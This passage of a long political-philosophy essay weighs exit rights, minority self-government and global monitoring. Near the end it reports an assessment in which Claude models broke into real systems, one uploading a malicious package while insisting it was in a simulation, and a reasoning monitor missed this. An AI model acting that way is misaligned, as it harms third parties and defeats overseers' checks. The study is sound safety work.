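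Kukathas's other main objection is that Kymlicka's theory needs a liberal state but won't let that state act as one. Kymlicka says that liberals should "reject" internal restrictions. Kukathas replies that if this means only that they should disapprove, it makes no practical difference to the people living under those restrictions. If it means more, the state must intervene, and minorities don't have the self-government that Kymlicka promised them. Kukathas thinks liberalism itself gives a reason not to intervene. On his reading, Kymlicka can offer only an excuse, and to offer an excuse is to admit that something has gone wrong. Brian Barry, whom Peetush quotes, objects from the other side that Kymlicka abandons the individual when individual and collective autonomy conflict.

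The first half of Kukathas's dilemma is too hasty. Outsiders who judge a restriction unjust may act differently even if they never use force, because they can use that judgment to decide which side to support in a local dispute and whom to offer asylum. Kukathas lists several such measures in a footnote, including sanctuary, public campaigns and the withdrawal of resources, and he acknowledges that Kymlicka would accept many of them. As with the journalist's sentence, someone can also call a restriction unjust without claiming the authority to end it by force.

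Kukathas's stronger objection is that the book devotes most of its attention to what values a society should live by and too little to who has authority when cultures disagree about justice. Kymlicka's proposal for an international court, published the following year, partly answers this. It takes the final decision away from the majority's state, so his theory no longer depends on that state being both liberal and trustworthy. But the tribes would accept the court because they had agreed to it and because it would bind the other side too. A society that never agreed to the thin order could not accept the enforcer on the same basis.

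Peetush's complaint is almost the reverse of Barry's. He objects that Kymlicka uses "non-liberal" and "illiberal" interchangeably, when a society can be devoted to compassion or to the land without oppressing anyone. He also thinks Kymlicka's hope of liberalising such societies repeats a colonial habit of treating Western culture as the standard others should grow into. He would tolerate any society that respects basic human rights and allows meaningful dissent. This standard is close to what a thin order would need, because it doesn't require a society to value autonomy. It is stricter than Rawls's list of human rights, since a government that jails an accurate reporter does not allow meaningful dissent. But it might do little for the boy, who has never had the chance to form a dissenting view.

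### Hungary and the European Union

Körtvélyesi and Majtényi, two Hungarian legal scholars, apply theories like Kymlicka's to whole countries. The European Union must respect its members' national identities, but its treaties also commit every member to shared values such as equality. Some governments define their national identity in ways that breach those values, and the two scholars use Hungary as their main example. They argue that the Union's problem resembles that of a liberal state with an illiberal minority.

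Körtvélyesi and Majtényi distinguish exclusive values, which favour a dominant ethnicity or religion, from inclusive ones such as equal citizenship. Almost every constitution contains some exclusive elements, and outsiders can tolerate a few. But the two scholars argue that a critical mass of such elements undermines democracy, both in the country and in the European Union.

The comparison is useful because a national government can be in the minority within the Union while holding power over minorities at home. The rest of the Union can outvote Hungary, a small country, but Hungary's government has power over its own ethnic minorities, critics and courts. It can therefore ask the Union for an external protection and use it to impose internal restrictions. On Kymlicka's theory, the Union should help Hungarians preserve their language and culture, but should not accept national identity as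 a defence for discriminating against other Hungarians. Any government in a thin order could likewise demand non-interference in the name of a people and use it against some of them.

In other respects Hungary is very unlike an Indian tribe. It has an army and a vote in the Union's decisions, and nobody conquered it to make it a member. It accepted the Union's values when it joined in 2004. For more than a decade before that, Western democracies had made the treatment of minorities in the region an international concern because they feared ethnic war, as Kymlicka described in a 2004 talk, *The Internationalization of Minority Rights in Postcommunist Europe*. Kymlicka counts past agreements among the factors that bear on intervention, so the Union has more right to press Hungary than Washington has to press the Pueblo. Hungary may also leave the Union, whereas the societies in a thin order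 could not leave and might never have promised to accept its values.

The Union's strongest procedure, Article 7 of its main treaty, can take away a member's vote. All the other governments must first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the shared values, so a single ally can block it. The European Parliament began the procedure against Hungary in 2018, and the Union then turned to money and the courts. In December 2022 the other governments suspended about €6.3 billion in funds over corruption and weak legal safeguards. In June 2025 an adviser to the Union's highest court concluded that a Hungarian law restricting what minors may see about homosexuality breached the shared values themselves. Kymlicka's account allows all these measures, since nobody proposed military intervention. An enforcer would not need the other governments' agreement, so it could act where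 one government can block the Union. But the need for agreement also protects members from an overbearing centre, and a thin order would have to provide that protection another way.

### Two verdicts on five cases

Neither Kukathas nor Kymlicka wrote about the five cases, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from their theories.

| Case | Kukathas: has anyone violated a right? | Kukathas: who may act? | Kymlicka: is it unjust? | Kymlicka: who may act? |
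|---|---|---|---|---|
| The believer who wants to be a judge | No, as long as she may leave | Her own community, if her society tolerates its courts | Yes, she lacks equal civil rights | Local reformers, with outside criticism and support |
| The jailed journalist | Yes, because he can't leave | Other societies may shelter him, but nobody has the job of freeing him | Yes, the state has punished him for dissent | Local reformers, foreign critics and an international court, without force |
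| The woman who left her faith | No, because she may go | The two sides, who must settle the terms themselves | Yes, she pays a heavy penalty for changing religion | The same as for the journalist |
| The boy with the AI tutor | No | His parents and community | Yes, he can't learn what else he might choose | Outsiders may press for better schooling; a liberal state could require it of recent immigrants |
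| The threatened villagers | Yes | No definite answer | Yes, a grave abuse | Outsiders, by force if necessary |

Kymlicka and Kukathas disagree about justice in the cases of the believer, the woman and the boy. The woman's case resembles a real one that Kymlicka discusses, *Hofer v. Hofer*. The Hutterites, who own all property in common, expelled two lifelong members of a colony for apostasy. The men sued for a share of the assets their labour had helped to build, and Canada's Supreme Court ruled for the church. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that this is almost impossible for people who would lose everything they had by doing so. Kymlicka's emphasis on autonomy puts him close to Pigeon. Kukathas holds that people are no less free to leave because they would lose a great deal by leaving.

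Yet neither of them would use force to overrule the family court, the law on judges or the elders. In these cases, their disagreement affects what outsiders may say and whom they may help, but both would tell the enforcer to stay out.

Kukathas and Kymlicka agree that the journalist's government has wronged him, but for different reasons. The difference would matter if the government released him on condition that he go abroad and never return. Kukathas would have little left to object to, because the journalist would no longer be a prisoner. Kymlicka would still see an injustice, because the journalist could no longer take part in his country's politics and people there would still be unable to read his reports.

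The villagers' case is the only one in which the main question is who may act. Both theories condemn the attack, but Kymlicka treats abuses on this scale as grounds for intervention, while Kukathas leaves that question open. Kymlicka would also have tried to help earlier, by giving the villagers secure rights to their land before anyone tried to take it. Kukathas opposes special rights of this kind.

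Kymlicka counts dissenters' ability to leave among the considerations that bear on intervention. The case for helping the woman who left her faith therefore grows stronger if, without money or her children, she has no real chance of a life elsewhere. The law does not settle whether she has that chance.

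## Exit: when the freedom to leave is real

A government can abolish its exit visas and still keep almost everyone in. People have formal exit when no law forbids them to leave, and effective exit when they have a real chance to leave. To have that chance, a person must know that there are other places to live, be able to get out safely, have something to live on, and find a society that will admit her. Her rulers must also be unable to punish the people she leaves behind.

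The woman who left her faith has formal exit and probably safe passage, but she doesn't have the means to leave, because the family court gave her share of the house and savings to her husband's relatives. Nobody has threatened her children, so they aren't hostages in the usual sense. But she may at least see them if she stays, and that could hold her there as firmly as a threat would.

Leaving is hard even when nobody tries to prevent it. In *The Right to Emigrate*, Sharp (2023) divides the difficulties into exit costs, which are the friends, family and culture a person gives up; mobility costs, such as fares and visas; and entry costs, such as learning a language and finding work. Governments can reduce all of these, for example by letting emigrants return so that they don't lose their families for good. Sharp thinks an emigrant's own state owes her some of this help, especially if she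 is badly off. A state that persecutes her is unlikely to provide it, so in a thin order the help would usually have to come from the enforcer or from other societies.

Kukathas would say that none of these burdens makes anyone less free to leave. That may be a fair use of the word "free", but a thin order relies on exit to protect people in societies it otherwise leaves alone, and a right to leave doesn't protect them if they can't use it.

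### Leaving with nothing

A person may have little to live on after leaving a community. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), for example, Canada's Supreme Court refused two Hutterites a share of their Manitoba colony's assets after the colony had expelled them for joining the Radio Church of God.

The ruling followed from the Hutterites' common ownership. Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that a colony holds its land, farms and workshops in trust for all its members. Most members live and work there from birth to death. People who leave or are expelled take only the skills they have learned, unless the colony chooses to give them something.

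Canadian tax law treated the members in the same way. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that the government could tax several Hutterites only on the subsistence they received, not on a share of their colony's profits. The law was at least consistent, since it didn't tax Hutterites on wealth they could never take away, but it also meant that someone could work for forty years without acquiring anything to leave with.

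There is a reasonable case for the Supreme Court's decision. Farmland is hard to divide, and if a colony had to pay every departing member a full share, a few departures might force it to sell its land, ending common ownership for people who still believed in it. But the decision also put the state's courts and police behind the colony. Without that backing, the colony might have had to negotiate with the men it expelled.

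A smaller payment could solve much of this problem. A colony might owe each departing adult enough for a year's rent and some training, perhaps with more for those who had worked longest. This would be far less than a share of the land and would be unlikely to bankrupt a working farm. Hutterites could still object that the state was making them subsidise apostasy. I think that would be a real harm to them, but a smaller one than the harm to a person who leaves and arrives in Winnipeg at fifty with no money.

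Fair procedure does little to make up for leaving without money. In a later case that Esau describes, the Supreme Court cancelled the expulsion of several Hutterites from another Manitoba colony because the colony hadn't given them proper notice. The colony then gave notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions, and the men again had no claim to a share of the colony's property, although they had lived there all their lives.

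The woman who left her faith has a stronger complaint than the Hutterites did. Nobody in a Hutterite colony owns a share of its property, whether they believe or not. In her society people own houses and savings, and the court took hers because she stopped believing. A world order could therefore let religious communes keep their common property and still forbid courts to confiscate the property of people who leave their faith.

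### Somewhere to go

A person with money and an open route out still needs a country that will let her in. Rawls says in *The Law of Peoples* that a decent society must let people emigrate and help them do it, because it might not give religious minorities equal freedom. He considers the objection that a right to leave has no point unless some country has to accept the person who leaves. He replies that many rights depend on someone else in this way. The right to marry, for example, takes two people to use and doesn't entitle anyone to a spouse.

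Rawls may not have expected many people to be stranded. He thought that persecution, political oppression and hunger cause much of the world's migration, and that these causes would disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples. But he required decent societies to allow emigration because some of their members would lack equal freedom, and those people may want to leave even if nobody persecutes them.

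The comparison with marriage doesn't work well either. Failing to find a spouse doesn't put a man under anyone's power, but a dissident whom no country will admit remains under the government she wanted to escape. Emigration therefore can't make up for her unequal freedom at home.

Sharp argues that countries that turn people away share responsibility for what happens to them. Fugitive slave laws in the United States made it much harder to escape a slave owner, because runaways could expect even people who owned no slaves to send them back. In Sharp's view, governments that guard their borders and return the people they exclude similarly make it harder to escape one another's rulers.

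At a minimum, he thinks each person should have at least one decent country to go to, so an offer from North Korea wouldn't count. He doesn't conclude that every country must admit everyone. But countries would have to cooperate to guarantee everyone a place and share the cost, so none could settle its immigration policy entirely alone.

That would be awkward for a thin order. If each society decides whom to admit, all of them could refuse the journalist without breaking a rule. But if the enforcer assigned him to one, it would overrule that society on a question many communities care about intensely. A strict religious settlement might object more to being forced to admit unbelievers than to almost anything else the enforcer could do. One way to avoid this problem is a territory that belongs to no particular society and takes anyone who comes.

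### What staying proves

Defenders of non-interference often argue that if a member stays in a group despite harsh treatment, and nothing objectively stands in the way of her leaving, the state should infer that she values membership more than an end to the treatment. Weinstock (2005) describes this reasoning in *Beyond exit rights* and says it dominates the philosophical debate.

A small example shows how much depends on the condition that nothing stands in her way. Suppose a woman values her life inside her society at 20 and the life she could have outside at 80. If guards catch her trying to leave, her life will be worth −60. The attempt itself costs her 10 in money and distress, whether or not it succeeds. With an even chance of success, trying to leave is worth:

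0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−60) − 10 = 40 − 30 − 10 = 0

Staying is worth 20, so she stays. If her chance of success rises to 90%, the attempt is worth 72 − 6 − 10 = 56, and she goes. She tries to leave whenever that chance is above about 64%. The table shows variations on this example, assuming that being sent back is no better than being caught.

| Her situation | Value of trying to leave | What she does |
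|---|---|---|
| Even chance of getting out | 0 | Stays |
| 90% chance of getting out | 56 | Goes |
| 90% chance of getting out, but the only country in reach sends half of all arrivals back | −7 | Stays |
| 90% chance of getting out, but she has learned to think that life outside is worth only 20 | 2 | Stays |
| Certain to get out, but life outside without her children is worth only 25 | 15 | Stays |

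In the first three rows she wants the same things and would much rather live outside. An observer who sees only whether she stays would conclude in two of those cases that she prefers life at home. Her decision depends mostly on the guards and the neighboring country's border policy. So staying is weak evidence of consent unless we already know that she could have left safely and had a fair idea of what she would find.

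Sharp reaches a similar conclusion about the theory, associated with John Locke, that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. Valid consent has to be informed and voluntary, and the person must have an alternative that doesn't involve extreme hardship. Sharp doubts that emigration could often meet that standard, even if governments helped pay for it, because people also have a right to stay where they are.

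The example also shows why safe passage matters to people who never leave. If the woman had a 50% chance of escaping, her rulers could cut the value of her life from 20 to 1 and she would still stay. If she had a 90% chance, they would have to raise it above 56 to keep her. Sharp points out more generally that people who can credibly threaten to leave have more bargaining power, just as workers do when a town has more than one employer.

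This only works if the rulers want to keep her. The gunmen would be glad to see the villagers go. A corrupt ministry might feel the same about the journalist, and an open border would give it an easy way to get rid of critics. Sharp cites research by Pfaff and Kim that found less protest where there was more emigration. He thinks this helps autocrats only when they can keep most people in while pushing selected critics out, and that a real right to leave would prevent that. He may be right about most autocrats, but a government that depends on oil or AI for its income may not need many of its citizens.

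### Women and the ties that hold them

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin argues that the right to leave fails girls because of how they grow up. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, learn that a good woman serves her family, and marry young, often to a man their parents picked. This makes it harder for a woman to support herself elsewhere, or even to imagine trying. Okin also thinks that many women want fair treatment within their culture, and that it is unjust to make them choose between the two.

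Fagan adds the example of Sawitri Saharso's study of abused wives in the Hindustani community in the Netherlands, who had the same legal right to divorce as other Dutch residents. According to Saharso, their upbringing taught them to obey their husbands unconditionally, and a woman's standing in the community depended on her marriage. A wife who left could expect to lose her place in the community, and her parents might not take her back because of the shame.

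Fagan distinguishes these constraints by how they work. A community may forbid something outright, or it may threaten to banish anyone who does it. He thinks philosophers overlook another constraint, which is that leaving may require a woman to become a different person in her own eyes. One wife he quotes compared her culture to the blood in her veins.

I don't think this last constraint shows that such women are unable to leave. The same wife called the honour she had to uphold "false", so she was capable of judging her culture. The loss of identity is probably better seen as a strong deterrent, which will stop some women but not others. A shelter, an income and new friends could make leaving easier without anyone having to treat a woman's attachment to her culture as an incapacity.

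Kukathas's later chapter, *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012), opens with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman, wrote in 1899. Kartini says she thinks day and night about how to escape her country's strict customs. She writes that she could break with tradition, but not with her parents, whom she loves and to whom she owes everything.

Her letter shows that not everything that keeps a person at home is an injustice. A father does not wrong his daughter merely because her love for him keeps her there, and no enforcer should try to weaken that tie. But officials would wrong her if they threatened to ruin her father unless she came home. A rule against taking hostages should therefore cover threats and reprisals, but not ordinary affection.

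But Kartini's letter also counts against relying on exit. The more a person loves her family, the harder it is for her to use her right to leave, and she shouldn't have less protection at home because of that. Sharp explicitly disagrees with Kukathas here. Sharp thinks being able to emigrate makes unequal power less bad, but he denies that it makes otherwise intolerable inequality acceptable.

Green (1998) begins *Rights of Exit* by noting that people who complain about a church or a club are often told to love it or leave it. He notes that such groups impose rules that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them. Against Kukathas, he argues that it isn't enough to say people may freely take on serious risks. We have to ask whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that its members need no right except the right to leave.

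The freedom to leave clearly excuses how a chess club treats its members. It is much less clear that it excuses a religious community that supplies a person's home, work and marriage. Comparisons with such groups barely apply under a minimal world order, because the societies it tolerates are states or very like states. Anyone who leaves one takes on all the risks of emigration. Few people think that an open border excuses a government that jails its critics, and it is hard to see why it should excuse a tolerated society that does the same.

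### Embassies on every island

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* contains the most detailed plan for a world government whose main job is to protect people's freedom to leave their communities. He imagines a conservative Christian colony in which a couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into the nearest embassy of the central government, which he calls UniGov, and ask to leave. UniGov flies her out the next day for free. If anyone blocks her way, threatens her family or puts the slightest pressure on her to stay, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field."

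Alexander sees that this isn't enough for children, who may not know they can leave or may feel that leaving would be a betrayal. So UniGov also enforces fairly strict laws on how communities raise children. Whatever else children study, they must take a class in which a UniGov representative teaches them about the other communities, gives them a basic picture of the world, and tells them where to go if they want to leave.

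The list of destinations always begins with the capital, which UniGov runs directly and which admits anyone. It ends with a reminder that people who find enough supporters can have a ship and start their own community. The plan addresses knowledge, safe passage, admission and reprisals against families, but it is vaguer about how people will live after they arrive.

Alexander's proposal even includes a tax on some departures. He worries that parents will move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, then leave once their children have grown up. He suggests charging them extra afterwards. But he sees that a lesbian who escaped the Christian colony might end up paying the people who oppressed her, so he would send the money to UniGov instead. She would still pay more for leaving. Sharp also allows exit taxes, but he has in mind the very rich, who can use the threat of leaving to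 get their way.

The penalty for obstructing an exit is presumably a joke, but if UniGov seriously punished a whole city because one father locked his daughter in, it would punish the other daughters too. And if "the slightest" pressure counts, Kartini's parents could be punished for weeping. An enforcer would need to penalise only the particular people who obstruct or threaten, and tolerate a great deal of persuasion.

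The compulsory class is harder to fix. Someone has to decide what a neutral picture of the world contains, and that person would decide what every child in every society is taught in the class. Alexander doesn't say who writes the lessons, or how the communities that pay for UniGov can remove its officials. Religious parents could reasonably suspect that the class was meant to recruit their children to other societies. They would have less reason to suspect this if it stuck to a few checkable facts, such as which societies exist, what their laws permit and how to apply to live there.

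Easy exit may also weaken communities. People who lose an argument or face a fine could leave, and a small settlement might not survive many departures. A bigger settlement could offer hospitals, jobs and entertainment that its neighbours lacked, but people might then put up with oppression to keep them.

Alexander himself has the opposite worry, that hardly anyone would leave. Americans can get a passport cheaply, and many say they prefer Canada's policies, but very few move there. They rarely move between states for political reasons either. People have property, friends, family and jobs where they live. He concludes that those who can leave a country are mostly very poor refugees and very rich people, and that the archipelago isn't a practical solution.

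I think this evidence shows less than he suggests. Most of the Americans he has in mind are annoyed by their government rather than in danger from it. His own examples of successful exit are Jews who left Eastern Europe and Black Americans who left the South, and both groups had much stronger reasons to move. Exit may therefore work reasonably well as an escape from severe oppression, even if it does little to make governments compete for ordinary citizens.

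*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 blog post, defends Alexander's plan because it gives the central government so little to do. The post compares UniGov to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it says would lose all credibility in Iran if activists used it to promote feminism. An enforcer that only protected the freedom to leave might likewise keep the trust of societies that would resist a general defender of rights. This is a good argument for a narrow mandate, but the post makes UniGov's sound narrower than it is. Alexander added laws on bringing up children because he saw that tickets and embassies weren't enough, and traditional societies care about few things more than their children.

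### How AI could close or open the way out

Keeping children away from the outside world has always been hard work. Parents have to vet books and friends, find teachers who share their beliefs, and do without many things other people enjoy. Their children often grow up without the qualifications and contacts that would help them earn a living. These difficulties have given children some protection, because they push even strict parents to allow some outside influence.

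AI could remove most of them. An AI tutor can teach advanced mathematics while leaving out anything the elders dislike. Other systems can write plenty of good novels with approved morals and read a teenager's messages for signs of doubt. If machines do most of the work and the community shares the income, ignorance of the outside world no longer makes anyone poor. The boy in our cases already has such a tutor. In this future, he would also lack the chance encounters, such as with a stray book or a talkative cousin, that have given earlier children like him their first idea of life elsewhere.

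His elders might also have a better case for restricting outside contact than their predecessors did. The outside world could be full of AI systems that study each person and work out how to manipulate them, and a parent would be right to keep a twelve-year-old away from those systems. An order that forced every community to open its networks could expose children to manipulation that harms them more than a narrow education would.

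Aaron Aggarwal warns that closed borders trap a community's own members, but that if an order removes the barriers to free them, it makes it easier for one culture to overrun the rest. He calls this trade-off the symmetry problem in Ramsahoye's article. He adds that communities may each adopt barriers without a tyrant imposing them, because they fear that communities without any will disappear.

Ramsahoye suggests that, at the extreme, states could produce people whose values fit the society from the start. The border would then need no guards because nobody would want to leave. This is speculative, but it is a technical form of Nozick's problem of the contented slave, and no version of the right to leave can solve it. Any protection would have to limit what a society may do to people's minds before they are able to object.

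Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective, but he does not settle whether they can. One possibility is to distinguish between what outsiders send in and what members ask for. A community could block all advertising, propaganda and unsolicited messages, but it could not punish an adult for asking what life is like elsewhere or stop her from getting an honest answer. For children, the order might forbid AI tutors to lie about other societies or dodge direct questions about them. That would help the boy, who has been asking, but not a child whose tutor had kept the subject from ever occurring to her. Some minimum of unrequested information, like Alexander's class, may therefore be unavoidable.

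The same technology could also make leaving much easier than it has ever been. An enforcer could answer a woman's questions in private and in her own language. It could find a society willing to admit her, travel with her to the border, teach her the new language on the way and help her find work. It could also warn her government not to harm her brother. In the worked example, her chance of success would approach 100%, she would lose almost nothing by trying, and she would know fairly accurately what her new life would be like. If she still stayed, that would be much stronger evidence than it is now that she wanted to.

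Such a guide should answer questions but not recruit. If it knew her well enough to describe exactly what she would gain, it could probably also talk her into going, and elders could fairly complain if it emptied their villages that way. It would also have to keep its promises about her brother for years after she left, because an official might later find a quiet pretext to dismiss him. An enforcer that can carry people out of any society can also take people who don't want to go, so it should need a clear request from the person herself.

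### People whom exit cannot help

Young children can't use a right to leave, however good the arrangements are, and the adults who decide for them may be the ones they need protection from. The right can help them later if they reach adulthood knowing that they have a choice, but leaving can't undo an injury. A right that a girl can't use until she is eighteen won't protect her if her parents plan to subject her to genital cutting next month.

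Prisoners pose a different problem, since every society locks up some people who would rather leave. A rule from extradition law could help decide which of them should be free to go. Countries often refuse to hand over a suspect unless the act is a crime in both places. A minimal order could similarly let a prisoner leave for any society that would admit him and doesn't regard what he did as a crime. A journalist jailed for criticizing the government would qualify, but a thief would have trouble finding a society that doesn't punish theft. A government could evade the rule by charging a critic with tax fraud, so someone would still have to examine the evidence.

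Some people can leave but don't want to. The believer who would like to be a judge has a shop, a congregation and a country she considers her own, and she wants to serve on that country's courts rather than another's. For the villagers, well-organised resettlement might save their lives, which matters more than anything else if the enforcer can't or won't stop the gunmen. But it would also complete the expulsion, and armed men elsewhere would learn that a week's notice and two murders are enough to clear a village.

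Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, called the right to emigrate "one of the most useful and precious of all rights," as Sharp notes. Yet he criticised the movement to resettle Black Americans abroad. He had needed to escape from Maryland to be free, but that didn't give anyone else the right to tell him his home was in Africa.

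## Monitoring: what seeing every abuse would involve

An enforcer can help people leave, or protect those who stay, only if it knows that they are in trouble. Even with a camera on every street and a microphone in every phone, it would still have to detect that something had happened, understand what it was, and identify the people responsible.

In the threatened village, detection means noticing that someone has shot two people. Understanding means working out that the shootings are part of an attempt to drive out a minority and not, say, a feud over a debt. Attribution means finding out that some of the gunmen are soldiers, who sent them, and who told the police to stay away.

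### Why understanding is the hardest part

Abuse is easy to detect in most of our five cases. The law that keeps the believer from becoming a judge is public. Courts presumably kept records when they convicted the journalist and took the other woman's savings, and the boy's AI tutor could log every lesson. It can be difficult to tell who is responsible when soldiers take off their uniforms, but orders, payments and phone calls leave traces that a capable AI could often follow.

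Understanding an event is harder than seeing it, because the same visible facts can be an abuse or something innocent. A prisoner may be a thief or a critic, and a government can charge a journalist with tax fraud because he criticized a ministry. To tell punishment from persecution, the enforcer would have to work out whether the prosecutor would have brought the case if the journalist had praised the ministry. No recording would show this, although comparing his case with hundreds of similar ones might help.

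Fear and consent can also look alike. A wife who says she is happy to stay at home may mean it, or her husband may have frightened her into saying it. Her private messages to a sister might show which is true, but if she suspects that someone reads them, she will be careful there too.

In the boy's case, the enforcer could know every fact and still not know what to do. A complete record of his life would show a cheerful child who has never complained. Whether his elders wrong him depends on what adults owe children, and the enforcer can't learn that from better surveillance. An enforcer that acted only on grave abuses would rarely have to decide such questions.

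### Most alarms would be false

Suppose the enforcer checks all 8.2 billion people every day, and on any given day 1 person in 100,000 is suffering a grave abuse. Suppose it catches 99% of the real cases and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous.

- People suffering grave abuse: 8.2 billion ÷ 100,000 = 82,000
- True alerts: 82,000 × 0.99 ≈ 81,000
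- False alerts: about 8.2 billion × 0.001 ≈ 8.2 million
- Share of alerts that are right: 81,000 ÷ 8.28 million ≈ 1%

The system rarely makes a mistake about any particular person, but about 99 alerts in 100 would be wrong because far more people aren't being abused than are. If the errors were random, an ordinary person would have about a 30% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year.

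The obvious remedy is to check each alert again. The table assumes that every further check is as accurate as the first.

| Checks | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81,200 | 8.2 million | 1% |
| Two, fully independent | 80,400 | 8,200 | 91% |
| Two, but 1% of the first check's false alarms always fool the second | 80,400 | 90,100 | 47% |
| Two, but half of the first check's false alarms always fool the second | 80,400 | 4.1 million | 2% |
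| Three, fully independent | 79,600 | 8 | over 99.9% |

A second check helps enormously if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but it adds very little if both rely on the same out-of-date register or the same lying informant. Each check also misses some real victims, so the system would miss about 2,400 people a day with three checks, compared with 800 with one.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, ran a search of this kind on its own records to find out how often its models had broken into real computer systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four because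 it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic owned all these records and could read them freely, whereas an enforcer following up 8.2 million false alarms a day would be looking into the lives of people who had neither committed nor suffered abuse.

### What satellites can and can't show

Present systems are best at finding abuses that leave large marks on the ground. On 26 October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, took full control of the city of El Fasher. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab then found at least 150 clusters of objects "consistent with human remains" in satellite images of the area, according to JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). By 28 November, Middle East Eye reports, 57 of the clusters had disappeared, which suggested that someone had removed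 the bodies.

The lab also checked for signs it would expect to see, such as new graves. Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'* describes a cemetery where about 90 burial mounds appeared in the weeks before the takeover and none in the month after it. Since many people were dying, the lack of new graves probably means that the survivors were afraid to go out or had left the city.

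The lab attributed systematic mass killings to the RSF with a "high degree of confidence". It was less sure about some details, and could not establish to a high standard that every patch of disturbed earth was a mass grave. Witnesses described what satellite images could not show. One told Middle East Eye that the fighters had separated the men from the women and children and fired on the men.

The lab's report came out in December, too late for the people in the images. Researchers are trying to shorten the delay. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) uses machine learning to find fires soon after they start. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) cites an estimate of how many people had fled within Ukraine, based on counting cars in satellite images. Methods like these could show that a village has burned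 or emptied, but somebody would still have to find out why. They would also be of little use to our villagers before the deadline, because a threat doesn't show up in satellite images.

Measured accuracy can be far below the 99% in the example. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and select targets. According to Pentagon figures quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024, and current systems may do much better, but persecution is far harder to recognise than an object such as a truck.

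### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The case shows how a deadly mistake can survive several rounds of review. It is not a test of how an enforcer would perform, because nobody there was trying to protect dissidents.

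The school's site was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. But US databases still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

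The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. These reviews were not independent checks, because they relied on the same old record. So the United States had detected the school years earlier and still didn't understand what it was about to hit.

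People still dispute how much of the blame belongs to AI. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a first-day target, and that some military staff trusted the software too much and expected it to flag stale records. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who agree with the company. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran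 war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reviewed the evidence on 26 November.

These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and the software helped them act on it faster than anyone could check it. Maven cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and none of their remaining members looked at the Minab site before the strike.

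Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some errors. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Militaries could also be wrong to assume that AI makes them more careful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

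An enforcer would have better data than the Pentagon had, and it wouldn't need to hit a thousand targets in a day. But in the village it would have less than a week, and it could kill the villagers' own armed guards if it mistook them for the attackers.

### An AI that misreads where it is

The four incidents Anthropic found involve a different sort of mistake. In each test, the company gave a Claude model a fictional target to attack and told it it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, and it broke into real systems.

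In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing with its task.

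An enforcer with the same bias might decide that a crowd was a militia because it had been ordered to stop one. The comparison is limited because these models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the test, newer models acted in seriously harmful ways about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but 30% is still far too high for a system that nobody can resist.

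The investigation also suggests that a second check on an alert should start from the raw evidence, before the checker learns what the first system concluded. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor too. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same computer outputs one at a time and without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

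### When the state is the one watching

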